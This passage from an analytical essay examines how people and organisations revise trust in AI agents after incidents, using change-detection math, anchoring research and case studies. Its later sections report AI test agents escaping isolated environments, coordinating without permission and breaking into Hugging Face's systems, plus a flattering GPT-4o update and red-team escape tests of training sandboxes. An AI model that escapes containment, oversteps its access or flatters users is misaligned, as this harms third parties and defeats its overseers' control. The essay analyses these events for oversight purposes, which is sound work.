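Log loss doesn't measure how quickly a scheme leads to the right decision. Suppose an agent completes 100 clean weeks, then changes unnoticed and starts having incidents in 20% of weeks. Its owner suspends it when the estimated weekly incident rate reaches 5%. Under the forgetting scheme, this happens at the first incident, after about five weeks on average. The gamma prior and an Elo-type rule whose estimate was 1% before the change both take about 33 weeks, and usually six or seven incidents. The two-hypothesis prior never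 leads to suspension, because its estimate can't reach 5%.

The forgetting scheme is fast, but it would also suspend a sound agent that has incidents in 1% of weeks as soon as the first one occurred, or roughly every two years. A fair comparison would set each scheme's threshold so that all of them wrongly suspend sound agents equally often, then measure how long each takes to catch bad ones.

Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give the limit on what any scheme can achieve. When false alarms are very rare, the shortest possible average delay is approximately

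delay = ln(average time between false alarms) / average evidence per week from a bad system

The score measures evidence by the log-likelihood ratio used in Wald's test. If acceptable systems average 0.01 incidents a week and unacceptable ones 0.05, an unacceptable system adds about 0.04 to the score in an average week. Making false alarms ten times rarer delays its detection by about 57 more weeks. If acceptable systems have incidents in 2% of weeks and unacceptable ones in 20%, the same change delays detection by about eight more weeks.

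Better evidence can shorten the delay without causing more false alarms. *Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess* (2026) describes a version of Elo that uses the quality of individual moves as well as game results, and adapts to changes in skill significantly faster than ordinary Elo. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent would be to score its logged actions and near misses, provided the assessor separates the agent's performance from that of its human reviewers.

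Some researchers already propose judging AI monitoring in this way. In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) design a system that continually estimates how much a deployed AI system's data, hardware and model each contribute to its risk. They derive mathematical results on its detection delay and false-alarm probability under stated assumptions, but these don't show how the system would perform on a real incident record.

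The acceptable delay depends on the costs, which we earlier put at $100,000 per incident and $8,000 per week of suspension. Once the agent has gone bad, each week of use causes $20,000 of expected harm and avoids the $8,000 suspension cost, for a net loss of $12,000. Catching the change 28 weeks sooner therefore saves about $340,000. A false suspension under the forgetting scheme lasts about 14 weeks and costs about $98,000, after allowing for the incidents it prevents. With one false suspension every two years, the forgetting scheme is worth using if the owner expects the agent to go bad more often than about once every seven years.

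## Whether anchoring slows people's revisions

After an incident, people usually decide how far to lower their trust in an AI system, even when they can consult a formula. A common worry is that they revise too slowly because they stay close to the system's earlier rating. The evidence that people revise too slowly is different from the evidence that the earlier rating is the reason.

Psychologists call it anchoring when people's estimates stay too close to an initial figure. Under-reaction is a broader term for revising in the right direction but by less than Bayes' rule requires, whatever the cause.

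### Three causes of slow revision

The best-known demonstration of anchoring comes from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They rigged a wheel of fortune to stop at 10 or 65, spun it in front of people, and asked them what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. Although the number on the wheel had no bearing on the answer, the median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65.

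An old safety rating usually summarises real evidence, unlike a number from a spun wheel. Someone who stays close to a well-supported rating after one incident may therefore be following Bayes' rule. To demonstrate anchoring, a researcher has to show that the old rating influences people more than the evidence behind it justifies.

People can also under-react when nobody has given them a figure. The psychologist Ward Edwards called this conservatism in 1968. In his example, one bag holds 700 red chips and 300 blue ones, and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. Someone picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips from it, eight red and four blue. People typically put the chance that it is the mostly red bag at 70% to 80%. The correct answer is about 97%, because this draw is about 30 times as likely from the mostly red bag. An answer of 75% would be right if the draw were only three times as likely.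 Arguably, people were anchoring on the 50% they began with, so we can't identify the cause from slow revision alone.

The third cause is justified doubt about the evidence. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, study a person who follows Bayes' rule but isn't certain that the information comes from the process others have described. Applied to an incident report, their model replaces the usual likelihood ratio with

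effective likelihood ratio = (w × P(report if unsafe) + (1 − w) × r) / (w × P(report if safe) + (1 − w) × r)

Here w is the person's confidence that the reporting works as described, and r is the chance that faulty reporting would produce this report whether or not the system is safe. Suppose an owner is 90% confident in the reporting and starts with a 10% probability that the agent is unsafe, and faulty reporting would produce such a report in 5% of weeks. The table shows how far one report should move the owner's 10% probability for three kinds of incident, each ten times as likely with an unsafe agent as with a safe one.

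| Weekly chance of the incident, unsafe agent | Weekly chance, safe agent | Effective likelihood ratio | Probability of an unsafe agent after the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 8.0 | 47% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 3.4 | 27% |
| 0.2% | 0.02% | 1.3 | 13% |

An owner with complete confidence in the reporting would reach 53% in every row. The doubtful owner revises less as the incident becomes rarer, because a mistaken report becomes a more likely explanation. Noor and Yang give the example of a text message asking for money, which causes concern if it comes from a relative but looks like a scam if it comes from a distant acquaintance.

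The same doubts can make a reasonable person look stubborn. An auditor who thinks there is a 1% chance that the agent is unsafe finds the report in the first row surprising, so the auditor's confidence in the reporting falls from 90% to about 80%. A critic who puts that chance at 50% finds the report less surprising, and the critic's confidence in the reporting rises to about 95%. They disagree about how much to trust the same report, even though both have followed Bayes' rule. If investigators then confirm the incident from the agent's logs, the auditor no longer has this reason to revise slowly.

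An experiment can separate the three causes by changing one thing at a time.

| Cause | What the researcher changes | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Shows people different starting figures, chosen at random | Estimates differ between the groups |
| General under-reaction | Shows no figure, and lets people watch the evidence appear | People still revise too little |
| Doubt about the evidence | Makes the report rarer but keeps its likelihood ratio the same | People revise less |

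The last test is Noor and Yang's main contribution. They show that several prominent models of biased revision predict no change when a signal becomes rarer in this way. Their paper is theoretical, but they cite an experiment by Hu (2026) in which 95% of participants behaved as though they did not fully trust the information they received. If that is typical, some of what researchers have recorded as bias may be participants' doubt about the experiment.

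### An experiment with an AI assistant

The most direct evidence on AI comes from Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. They had 240 American adults work with a simulated AI assistant on three tasks of ten rounds each: finding grammar errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The researchers wrote the assistant's answers in advance so that it was right in 30% of the grammar rounds, 60% of the travel rounds and 90% of the picture rounds. They varied the task order between participants.

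In each round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

To calculate how far each person should have moved, the researchers needed to know how firmly that person held their first belief. Before each task, they therefore asked participants what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and what they would believe if it were wrong. The gap between the two gives the pseudo-count of the person's prior:

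pseudo-count = 1 / (belief if right − belief if wrong) − 1

Suppose a participant starts with an estimate of 70% and expects to move to 75% after a right answer or 58% after a wrong one. The starting estimate then carries about as much weight as five earlier answers, and one wrong answer should lower it by about 12 points.

Participants revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule implies. Across 3,430 updates, the slope relating actual revisions to Bayesian ones was 0.52 (standard error 0.06, 95% interval about 0.40 to 0.64). The participant in the example would therefore lower their estimate by about six points instead of 12. Looser checks on the hypothetical answers allowed up to 6,560 updates to be used and gave slopes between 0.47 and 0.49.

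A slope of 0.52 could change a decision about suspension. In the earlier example, one incident should raise an owner's probability that an agent is unsafe from 10% to 53%. An owner who made only 52% of that revision would stop at about 32%, just below the one-in-three threshold for suspending the agent. This estimate is rough, since the participants saw frequent and harmless mistakes.

Participants earned £2.25 plus a performance bonus of up to £3. Biswas and colleagues do not mention any payment for accurate estimates of the AI's reliability, so participants may have had little reason to consider each estimate carefully.

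The benchmark comes from each person's own hypothetical answers, so the slope compares how people expected to react with how they did react. Someone who exaggerated how much one error would change their mind would look conservative, even if their actual revision was reasonable or too large. Random errors in the hypothetical answers could also push the slope below 1. The strictest checks on those answers left fewer than half of the 7,200 rounds in the main analysis.

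The experiment doesn't isolate anchoring, because the researchers never varied a starting figure, but they describe one result as anchoring. Participants whose estimate was ten points higher at the end of one task began the next about three points higher, even though the AI's accuracy was different. This could also be because some people trust automation more than others and give high estimates in every task. When the researchers compared each participant only with themselves, the carry-over shrank to 0.4 points and was no longer statistically significant. That comparison may understate the effect, because each person changed tasks only twice.

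Carrying some belief about an assistant from one task to the next isn't necessarily a mistake. Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset between tasks as the rational benchmark, but participants used the same assistant throughout and could reasonably take its poor grammar as weak evidence about its travel planning.

Doubt about the evidence is a less likely explanation here, because participants saw the correct answer in every round. General under-reaction fits the results best, but this experiment's design can't rule out anchoring.

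### Evidence that people over-react

Other experiments appear to show the opposite problem, with people losing trust in AI after only a few errors. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and stated confidence. They judged whether each answer was right and bet up to 10 cents on that judgement. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could look up the answers.

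For one group, the AI's confidence was a reliable guide to whether its answers were right throughout. Another group saw ten questions with reliable confidence, then five wrong answers given with 70% to 100% confidence, then 45 more questions with reliable confidence. The first group bet about 7 cents on average, and the second about 5 cents. The second group was also worse at judging which answers were right, and after the errors it earned 4.0 cents per question, compared with 5.2 in the first group.

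The researchers then varied the number of confident errors.

| Confident errors | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Earnings from question 19 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 207¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 188¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 193¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 158¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 147¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 118¢ |

A single error had no statistically significant effect on bets, while five errors had a lasting effect. Nine errors reduced bets no more than five did, even though nine confident errors in a row are much stronger evidence that something is wrong.

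Dhuliawala and colleagues did not calculate how far bets should have fallen. The initial fall was probably justified. An AI that is right 70% of the time would give five wrong answers in a row only about 0.2% of the time, even without considering its stated confidence. The failure to recover is harder to justify, since participants had seen at least 25 reliable answers by question 40. But bets are an imperfect measure of belief. A player who cared only about average winnings would bet the full 10 cents on any judgement more likely to be right than wrong. Smaller bets may therefore show that participants disliked losing money, in which case their decision trust fell further than their estimate of the AI's reliability.

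*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 364 participants imagined they were screening images either for military threats or for social media content harmful to children. Most participants saw an AI make one mistake in 14 images, always a false alarm. The mistake was either minor or severe, and it came first, last or at a random point. A control group saw no mistakes.

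Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 5, averaging 2.72 when a severe error came last and 3.35 when a minor error came last. As one participant put it, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." The statistically significant differences between individual conditions were all in the military setting. When the researchers left out the participants who saw no errors, the combined effect of timing and severity weakened and was no longer significant.

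Giving the latest error some extra weight is reasonable if the system may have changed. With a forgetting factor of 0.95 per image, an error on the last image counts about twice as much as one on the first. But forgetting should affect minor and severe errors alike, and a late minor error didn't reduce trust more than an early one. Participants may have considered how harmful another severe error would be as well as how likely it was. A single trust rating can't separate the two, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone's estimate of the system's reliability fell too far.

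*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) comes closer to showing a mistake, because its participants lost money by abandoning the better forecaster. In most of its five studies, people forecast how well business students had done or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. Some first saw a statistical model's forecasts, some made their own, some did both and some did neither. They then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus. In one study, they chose between the model's forecasts and another person's.

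People's errors were larger than the model's every time, by 15% to 29% for the students and 90% to 97% for the airlines. Yet participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who had not. This was true even of those who had also seen human forecasts, although 83% of them had seen the model do better. In the first study, participants would have earned $1.78 on average by choosing the model and $1.38 by using their own forecasts.

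In all four studies that tested this, people lost confidence in the model after seeing its errors. Seeing human errors lowered confidence in the human in only one of the four, although those errors were larger. Dietvorst and colleagues therefore show that people judged the two forecasters by different standards, but not that confidence in the model fell further than Bayes' rule allows. Someone who expected near-perfect forecasts should lose confidence on discovering that the model was wrong by about 23 percentiles on average. The mistake was to switch to a worse forecaster. A company would make the same mistake if it suspended an agent after an incident and gave the work to staff who cause more incidents.

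### When people revise too much or too little

Psychologists have partly reconciled these results by looking at the kind of evidence people receive. Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky argued in 1992 that people pay too much attention to how striking evidence is and too little to how reliable it is. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, explain the idea with a coin that lands either heads 70% of the time or tails 70% of the time. Getting 32 heads in 60 flips is stronger evidence of a heads bias than getting four in five, although it looks less convincing. The strength of the evidence depends only on the difference between the number of heads and tails, which is four in the first case and three in the second, giving likelihood ratios of about 30 and 13 in favour of a heads bias.

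This helps explain why Edwards found that people under-react to evidence while other researchers found that they over-react. Studies that found under-reaction mostly used large samples, and studies that found over-reaction mostly used small ones. An AI company may make both mistakes, reacting too strongly to one alarming screenshot and too weakly to a small rise in incidents across a million tasks.

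Massey and Wu extended the argument to systems that may change without warning. In their experiments, a computer drew balls from a mostly red urn and could switch permanently to a mostly blue one. Participants saw the balls and judged whether the switch had happened. The right answer depended on how different the urns were and how often switches occurred.

Suppose 60% of the balls in the red urn are red, 60% of those in the blue urn are blue, and drawing starts from the red urn, with a 2% chance of a switch to the blue urn before each draw. If the first ball is blue, the probability that a switch has happened is only 3%. If each urn is instead 90% its own colour and the chance of a switch is 10%, that probability is 50%. A person who answered 20% both times would over-react in the first case and under-react in the second.

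In the three experiments, people over-reacted most often when the evidence was noisy and the system was stable, and under-reacted most often when the evidence was precise and the system was unstable. Massey and Wu attribute this to system neglect, meaning that people respond mainly to the signal and adjust too little for the system that produced it. Participants in a later experiment, *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, were told the relevant probabilities but still treated rare changes as too likely and frequent ones as too unlikely. They made similar mistakes about weak and strong evidence.

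Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler reached a similar conclusion in 2025 from experiments and from data on sports betting and financial markets. People inferred too much from weak signals and too little from strong ones. Their explanation is that people know which way to revise but are unsure how far, so their revisions vary less than the evidence does.

If the pattern holds for AI, people will revise their trust too slowly after the incidents that should change their minds most. In the earlier two-hypothesis example, an incident in an agent's first 10,000 tasks had a likelihood ratio of about 368 and raised the probability of a serious flaw from 5% to 95%. Someone who treated it as a typical warning, with a ratio of 10, would reach only 34%. Under-reaction should also be common soon after a major update, when a hidden change is more likely and old experience is less relevant. A vague complaint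 about a stable product is more likely to cause over-reaction.

System neglect makes relative predictions, so it can be consistent with people under-reacting everywhere, as long as they do so more with strong evidence and unstable systems. But it doesn't explain why participants in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues revised too little, by the researchers' benchmark, after a single right or wrong answer, which was fairly weak evidence. Most of the laboratory experiments also used probabilities of a few per cent or more, whereas an AI incident may happen once in 100,000 tasks.

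### Why credit ratings lag

Investors have long complained that credit-rating agencies are slow to downgrade companies in trouble, even though professional raters have more experience and better records than participants in an experiment. Edward Altman and Herbert Rijken examined this complaint in *How Rating Agencies Achieve Rating Stability* (2004) by comparing agencies' ratings with predictions from statistical models based on companies' finances.

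Part of the delay arose because agencies were trying to measure the risk of default over many years and gave little weight to short-term changes. But Altman and Rijken found that the agencies' policy on changing ratings mattered more. An agency typically left a rating unchanged until it was some distance from the rating the model predicted, and then closed only part of the gap.

As an invented example, suppose an agency lowers a rating only when it is at least two grades too high, and then closes half the gap. A company weakens by one grade every six months for two years.

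| Month | Grades the company has fallen | Grades the rating has fallen | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 12 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 18 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 24 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The first downgrade comes six months late. The rating then stays one grade too high indefinitely, because the remaining gap is too small to trigger another change. If the company had instead fallen four grades overnight, the agency would have lowered the rating by two grades at its first review and by one more at the next.

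When raters adjust only partway, one downgrade tends to follow another, so outsiders can detect under-reaction without knowing the true risk. As the Elo example showed, an accurate rating should stay the same on average. If ratings keep falling on average after a first downgrade, the first downgrades were too small on average. A regulator with ratings for enough AI systems could check for this.

However, an agency could produce predictable downgrades by following its written policy, even if every analyst privately held an accurate estimate, so such downgrades are not evidence of anchoring. Companies usually pay for their own ratings, which may give agencies another reason to delay downgrades.

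Credit rating agencies defend stable ratings by saying that their customers want them. Moody's has said that it changes a rating only when a company's risk has changed in a way that is likely to last. Many funds are allowed to hold only bonds above a certain grade, so a downgrade can force them to sell, and if it were quickly reversed, they would have sold unnecessarily. The same reasoning supports hysteresis in suspension decisions, discussed earlier, where switching back and forth is disruptive.

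The defence justifies changing permissions slowly, but not publishing an out-of-date estimate. When credit ratings change slowly so that pension funds can avoid trading, a bank that wants to know a borrower's risk today gets a worse answer. An assessor of AI systems can serve both kinds of customer by publishing an estimate that moves with every incident and a separate permission level that changes only when the estimate crosses a threshold. Users could then see that an agent had become riskier even while it kept its permissions.

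### Remedies for anchoring

Tversky and Kahneman found that paying people to be accurate didn't reduce the anchoring effect in their wheel experiment. Asking people to argue against the anchor has worked better. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) asked car experts to value a used car after hearing either a high or a low price. The price influenced the experts' valuations less when they first had to think of reasons why it might be wrong. A safety assessor could likewise argue against an agent's old rating, though arguing only against a favourable rating could make the new rating too low.

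Estimating before seeing the old rating should prevent it from acting as an anchor. But the old rating may contain years of useful evidence, which the final estimate should include. Bayes' rule lets assessors use that evidence without being anchored by it, because the likelihood ratio of an incident doesn't depend on the prior. One assessor can read the incident report without seeing the agent's rating and estimate how much more probable the incident is with an unsafe agent than with a safe one. A colleague then multiplies the old odds that the agent is unsafe by that ratio.

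The first assessor should see only the new evidence and general information about comparable systems. If the assessor also saw the agent's earlier record, that record could influence both the ratio and the old odds, and the calculation would count it twice.

The same division of work would make a good test for anchoring. A researcher could give two groups of assessors the same incident report but tell one group that the agent had a 5% chance of being unsafe and the other that it had a 30% chance. With a likelihood ratio of 10, the final estimates should be about 34% and 81%, but both groups should give the same ratio. If the first group gave lower ratios, the prior would be distorting how the assessors read the report. Doubt about the reporting couldn't explain the difference, because the effective likelihood ratio in Noor and Yang's model doesn't depend on the prior.

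Biswas and colleagues suggest showing users a running record of the AI's performance and how many answers that record covers. They did not test this, but it addresses general under-reaction more directly than hiding an old rating would. Showing that the AI got eight out of ten answers right would help people who lose track of the evidence, whether or not they ever saw a starting figure.

People who abandon a system too readily need a different remedy. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) found that people were more willing to use an imperfect forecasting model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. After an incident, a company could let staff approve or edit an agent's actions instead of making them choose between using it fully and suspending it. This may keep a useful agent in service, but it doesn't make anyone's estimate of the agent more accurate.

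Using a formula for the whole revision would remove anchoring from the arithmetic, but people would still choose the prior and the likelihood ratio, and they would have to keep using the formula. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* cites a survey of 240 firms in which many did not use forecasting algorithms, although the firms that did made fewer errors. A formula for revising trust will sometimes suspend a safe agent or clear an unsafe one, and experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that officials who see these errors may go back to their own judgement, even if it is worse.

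## What regulators and AI developers did after incidents

Regulators and developers seldom publish the estimates behind their decisions, so outsiders can rarely check whether their response to an incident was consistent with Bayes' rule. The Boeing 737 MAX is an exception. After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) quantified the risk but let the aircraft keep flying until a second crash.

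### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused MCAS, an automatic flight-control system, to push the nose down repeatedly. On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for this failure to their flight manuals. Airlines kept flying the aircraft while Boeing worked on new software.

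In early December FAA engineers estimated what would happen if nobody corrected the design. Their analysis, which a committee of the US House of Representatives published a year later, projected about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of a fleet of some 4,800 aircraft. In simplified form, the calculation was

expected crashes = flights × chance of the sensor fault per flight × chance that the crew fails to recover

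The engineers assumed that 99 crews out of 100 would recover.

Most of the 15 projected crashes lay decades ahead, so the case for grounding the aircraft immediately was weaker than the total suggests. If each aircraft flew for 30 years, the projection works out at about one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. Only about 350 aircraft were in service that winter, so the chance of a crash in the next three months was about 1%, and the expected toll was about two deaths. US transport officials valued preventing a death at roughly $10 million, or $20 million for two, and grounding 350 airliners for three months would have cost far more. An official who believed the estimate therefore had a reasonable argument for waiting until the software was ready.

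The weak point was the FAA's assumption that only one in 100 crews would fail to recover from the fault. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew faced the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. So one of the two crews known to have faced the fault had failed to recover, a result about 25 times as likely if half of all crews fail as it is if one in 100 does. Neither crew had seen the FAA's new instructions, and better-informed pilots might have done better, but the FAA needed strong evidence to assume their failure rate would be 50 times lower. If half of crews failed, the same arithmetic would give a 37% chance of another crash within three months.

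Boeing had also assumed that pilots would respond quickly when it designed the aircraft, and the first crash had cast doubt on that assumption. The engineers built a similar assumption into their estimate, so they left out much of what the crash had shown.

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people, after MCAS again responded to a faulty sensor reading. If the December estimate had been right, the chance of two such crashes so early in the fleet's life would have been below 1 in 1,000. China grounded the aircraft the next day and the European Union the day after that. The FAA followed on 13 March, citing new evidence that the two flights had behaved similarly.

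The FAA's revision after the first crash looks too small, mainly because of the assumption about pilots rather than the headline figure of 15. It is much harder to tell whether anchoring was the cause. The engineers may have started from the aircraft's certified safety and adjusted their estimate too little, or they may have accepted an optimistic view of pilots because they had little other data.

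The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after its second crash and let it return to service 20 months later. Its order of 18 November 2020 required airlines to first install software that compared two sensors instead of relying on one, and that prevented MCAS from activating repeatedly. Airlines also had to separate some wiring, test the sensors, make a test flight with each aircraft and give pilots new training. The order did not set a crash rate for the aircraft to achieve, and the aircraft could not build a safety record while grounded. The FAA based its renewed trust on removing a known cause, which is sensible when investigators understand the cause as well as they did here.

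### Withdrawing GPT-4o and suspending Cruise

OpenAI acted much faster after a faulty update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. Users soon found that the model flattered them excessively, and it sometimes encouraged their anger or impulsive plans. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

Three days was a reasonable response time. The new version had almost no record of its own, so the prior trust in it deserved little weight, and hundreds of millions of users were producing evidence about it. Withdrawing it also had few downsides because the old version was available to replace it.

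OpenAI was slower to act on warning signs before the release. In its later review, the company said that its standard tests and a trial with users had looked good, but that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test designed to measure flattery, and it released the update anyway. It should have given the good results little weight against the testers' doubts, because a flattering model would probably have produced good results too.

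On 24 October 2023 California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver, after one of the company's robotaxis dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco. On 2 October a human driver had hit the pedestrian and thrown her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath.

In a recall filing that November, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving a million miles a month would have one every ten months to eight years. Based on those figures alone, California might have let Cruise keep operating with restrictions while it corrected the software.

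But the department also said Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Officials said the company had not at first shown them footage of the car dragging the pedestrian. Cruise disputed this. If a company may be withholding evidence, a regulator has to place less trust in both its account of one crash and its clean record. The suspension therefore looks justified even though the estimated collision rate was low. California set no end date and told Cruise what it would have to do to get its permits back. Cruise never resumed its driverless service there.

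### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment, worked together without permission, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The table combines dates from OpenAI and from Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet |
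| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents cause an outage |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the affected service, and agents regain internet access |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A monitor alerts OpenAI, which begins stopping the tests |
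| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses this publicly |

OpenAI lowered its trust quickly once it understood what had happened. It began stopping the tests on the day of the alert in July and later quarantined the model mainly responsible. But almost eight weeks had passed between the first observations in May and the alert, and the agents had been inside Hugging Face's systems for about a week before OpenAI found out.

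OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the earlier observations or how much they mattered. It accepts that some early signs should have triggered a faster response, so its handling of the May evidence looks slow. From the outside, this also looks like anchoring, with OpenAI clinging to a favourable view of its models, but the support for that is weak because people can't revise an estimate using evidence that never reaches them.

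The repair in early July shows why a fix should address the right cause. OpenAI's security team treated the outage as a weakness in one service. They removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and the company restarted the tests. The agents found a new way out almost immediately, because the repair had not changed their willingness to look for one. An assessor who had seen only the server fault would have expected the repair to work, but the agents' behaviour in May was reason to expect them to try again.

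Better monitoring might have prevented the worst of the incident. According to OpenAI, the monitors it now uses would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, about nine days earlier than the actual alert. This estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitoring for exactly these kinds of behaviour during the investigation.

OpenAI kept its commercial products available while it paused research, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a smaller part in the incident. Its main argument for treating research and products differently is that customers use its models with protections that the tests lacked. In one evaluation, those protections could cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. Keeping the products available was therefore consistent with pausing research, but outsiders need to know the rate of serious incidents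 among customers to judge whether it was right.

### The August pause

OpenAI first stopped research models from working on tasks in which they could run code or reach the internet. It then checked each kind of work separately before allowing that work to resume. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks.

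The length of the pause is a poor measure of how far the incident lowered OpenAI's trust, because OpenAI was also responding to a second discovery. On 7 August it had determined that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its risk framework. A model at this level could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The Hugging Face incident could justify a pause on its own, because it raised the estimated chance that a model would overstep, and so could Astra's abilities, because they increased the harm that overstepping could do.

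OpenAI said it would keep its largest planned training run on hold while staff ran smaller ones, checked the safeguards and tried to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". Other work could resume once it met new security requirements, such as stronger isolation from the internet. In its August statements, OpenAI didn't specify how low the incident rate would have to be, or how much testing would be enough, to restart the largest run.

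A numerical condition might have required, for example, that agents in the smaller runs complete 30,000 closely monitored tasks without crossing a security boundary. By the rule of three, that would put the rate of crossings below 1 in 10,000 for those models and tasks. OpenAI would still have had to argue that a larger model would behave similarly, which would have been difficult because the models' unauthorised communication had become more serious during a single training run. OpenAI may therefore have had good reasons to avoid a single number, but without one, nobody outside the company can tell whether it restarted too soon.

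OpenAI says it expects staff to pause an activity if a monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This reverses the usual burden of proof. Suppose a pause costs $50,000 and would prevent $10 million of harm if the alert were real. Pausing is then worthwhile if the chance that the alert is real exceeds 0.5%, so staff should often stop work that turns out to be harmless. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers.

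Under the 30-minute rule, staff who are still undecided after 30 minutes must act, which limits how long an anchored judgement can delay a suspension. The rule has no effect on incidents that the monitors miss. OpenAI also clarified who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw no need for a similar pause, arguing that its guardrails prevented the kinds of misbehaviour that might require one. By 2 September, Anthropic had also paused some training after the incident in a UK AISI security test, Fortune (2026) reported.

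Anthropic changed course within two weeks, which is fast if the AISI incident was its first strong evidence. But by 24 July it had found three break-ins by its own models in a search of about 141,000 test runs. It regarded them as closer to operational failures, so it probably underestimated their strength as evidence. Its August position looks overconfident in hindsight, although its argument was still somewhat plausible because the three incidents came from tests without the usual safeguards.

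### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, after delaying it for extra safety testing. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level and said it had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful hacking. Only a limited number of organisations had access at first, and the strongest hacking abilities were to remain restricted to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

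A staged release like this gives a company evidence from real use before most customers depend on the model. But the full release was due within days, and a few days without incidents would show little about the risk of rare ones. So OpenAI had to rely mainly on its tests and safeguards.

Later that month, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, 11 days later. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company contained the incident and used the pause to strengthen its defences.

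A new breach soon after a repair is strong evidence that the repair was inadequate. Suppose, using invented figures, that OpenAI had been 80% confident that its August controls were good, and that breaches occur in 2% of months with good controls and 40% with poor ones. A breach in the first month would reduce that confidence to about 17%. This is why OpenAI was right to stop again instead of treating the second breach as a minor setback.

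The second pause was slightly shorter than the first. A second incident should usually lower trust further, but the shorter pause may have been reasonable because the September breach did much less damage and OpenAI had already built some of the necessary defences. Time spent paused is also a poor measure of caution, since a developer could learn more from running thousands of demanding tests in a few days than from waiting for months.

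Before restarting, OpenAI ran demanding tests in which teams of AI agents tried to break out of the restricted environments, and it fixed the weaknesses they found. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes agents escaping hardened virtual machines, finding new routes to the internet and communicating between supposedly separate tasks. Much the same abilities had caused trouble in July, so the August improvements had left serious gaps. OpenAI also made its training environments work offline, which should reduce the opportunity for an incident even if the models' behaviour stays the same.

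This was better evidence for restarting than two weeks of ordinary work without an incident would have been, because agents trying to escape are much more likely to expose a weakness. OpenAI reportedly restarted because it had found and fixed flaws, with no numerical limit on the remaining risk. Finding and fixing flaws doesn't show how many remain. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how many attempts failed after the last repair. If 3,000 independent attempts all failed, the upper bound on the success rate for that kind of attempt would be about 1 in 1,000. OpenAI's decision to stop looks sound, but it hasn't published enough for outsiders to assess the timing of the October restart.

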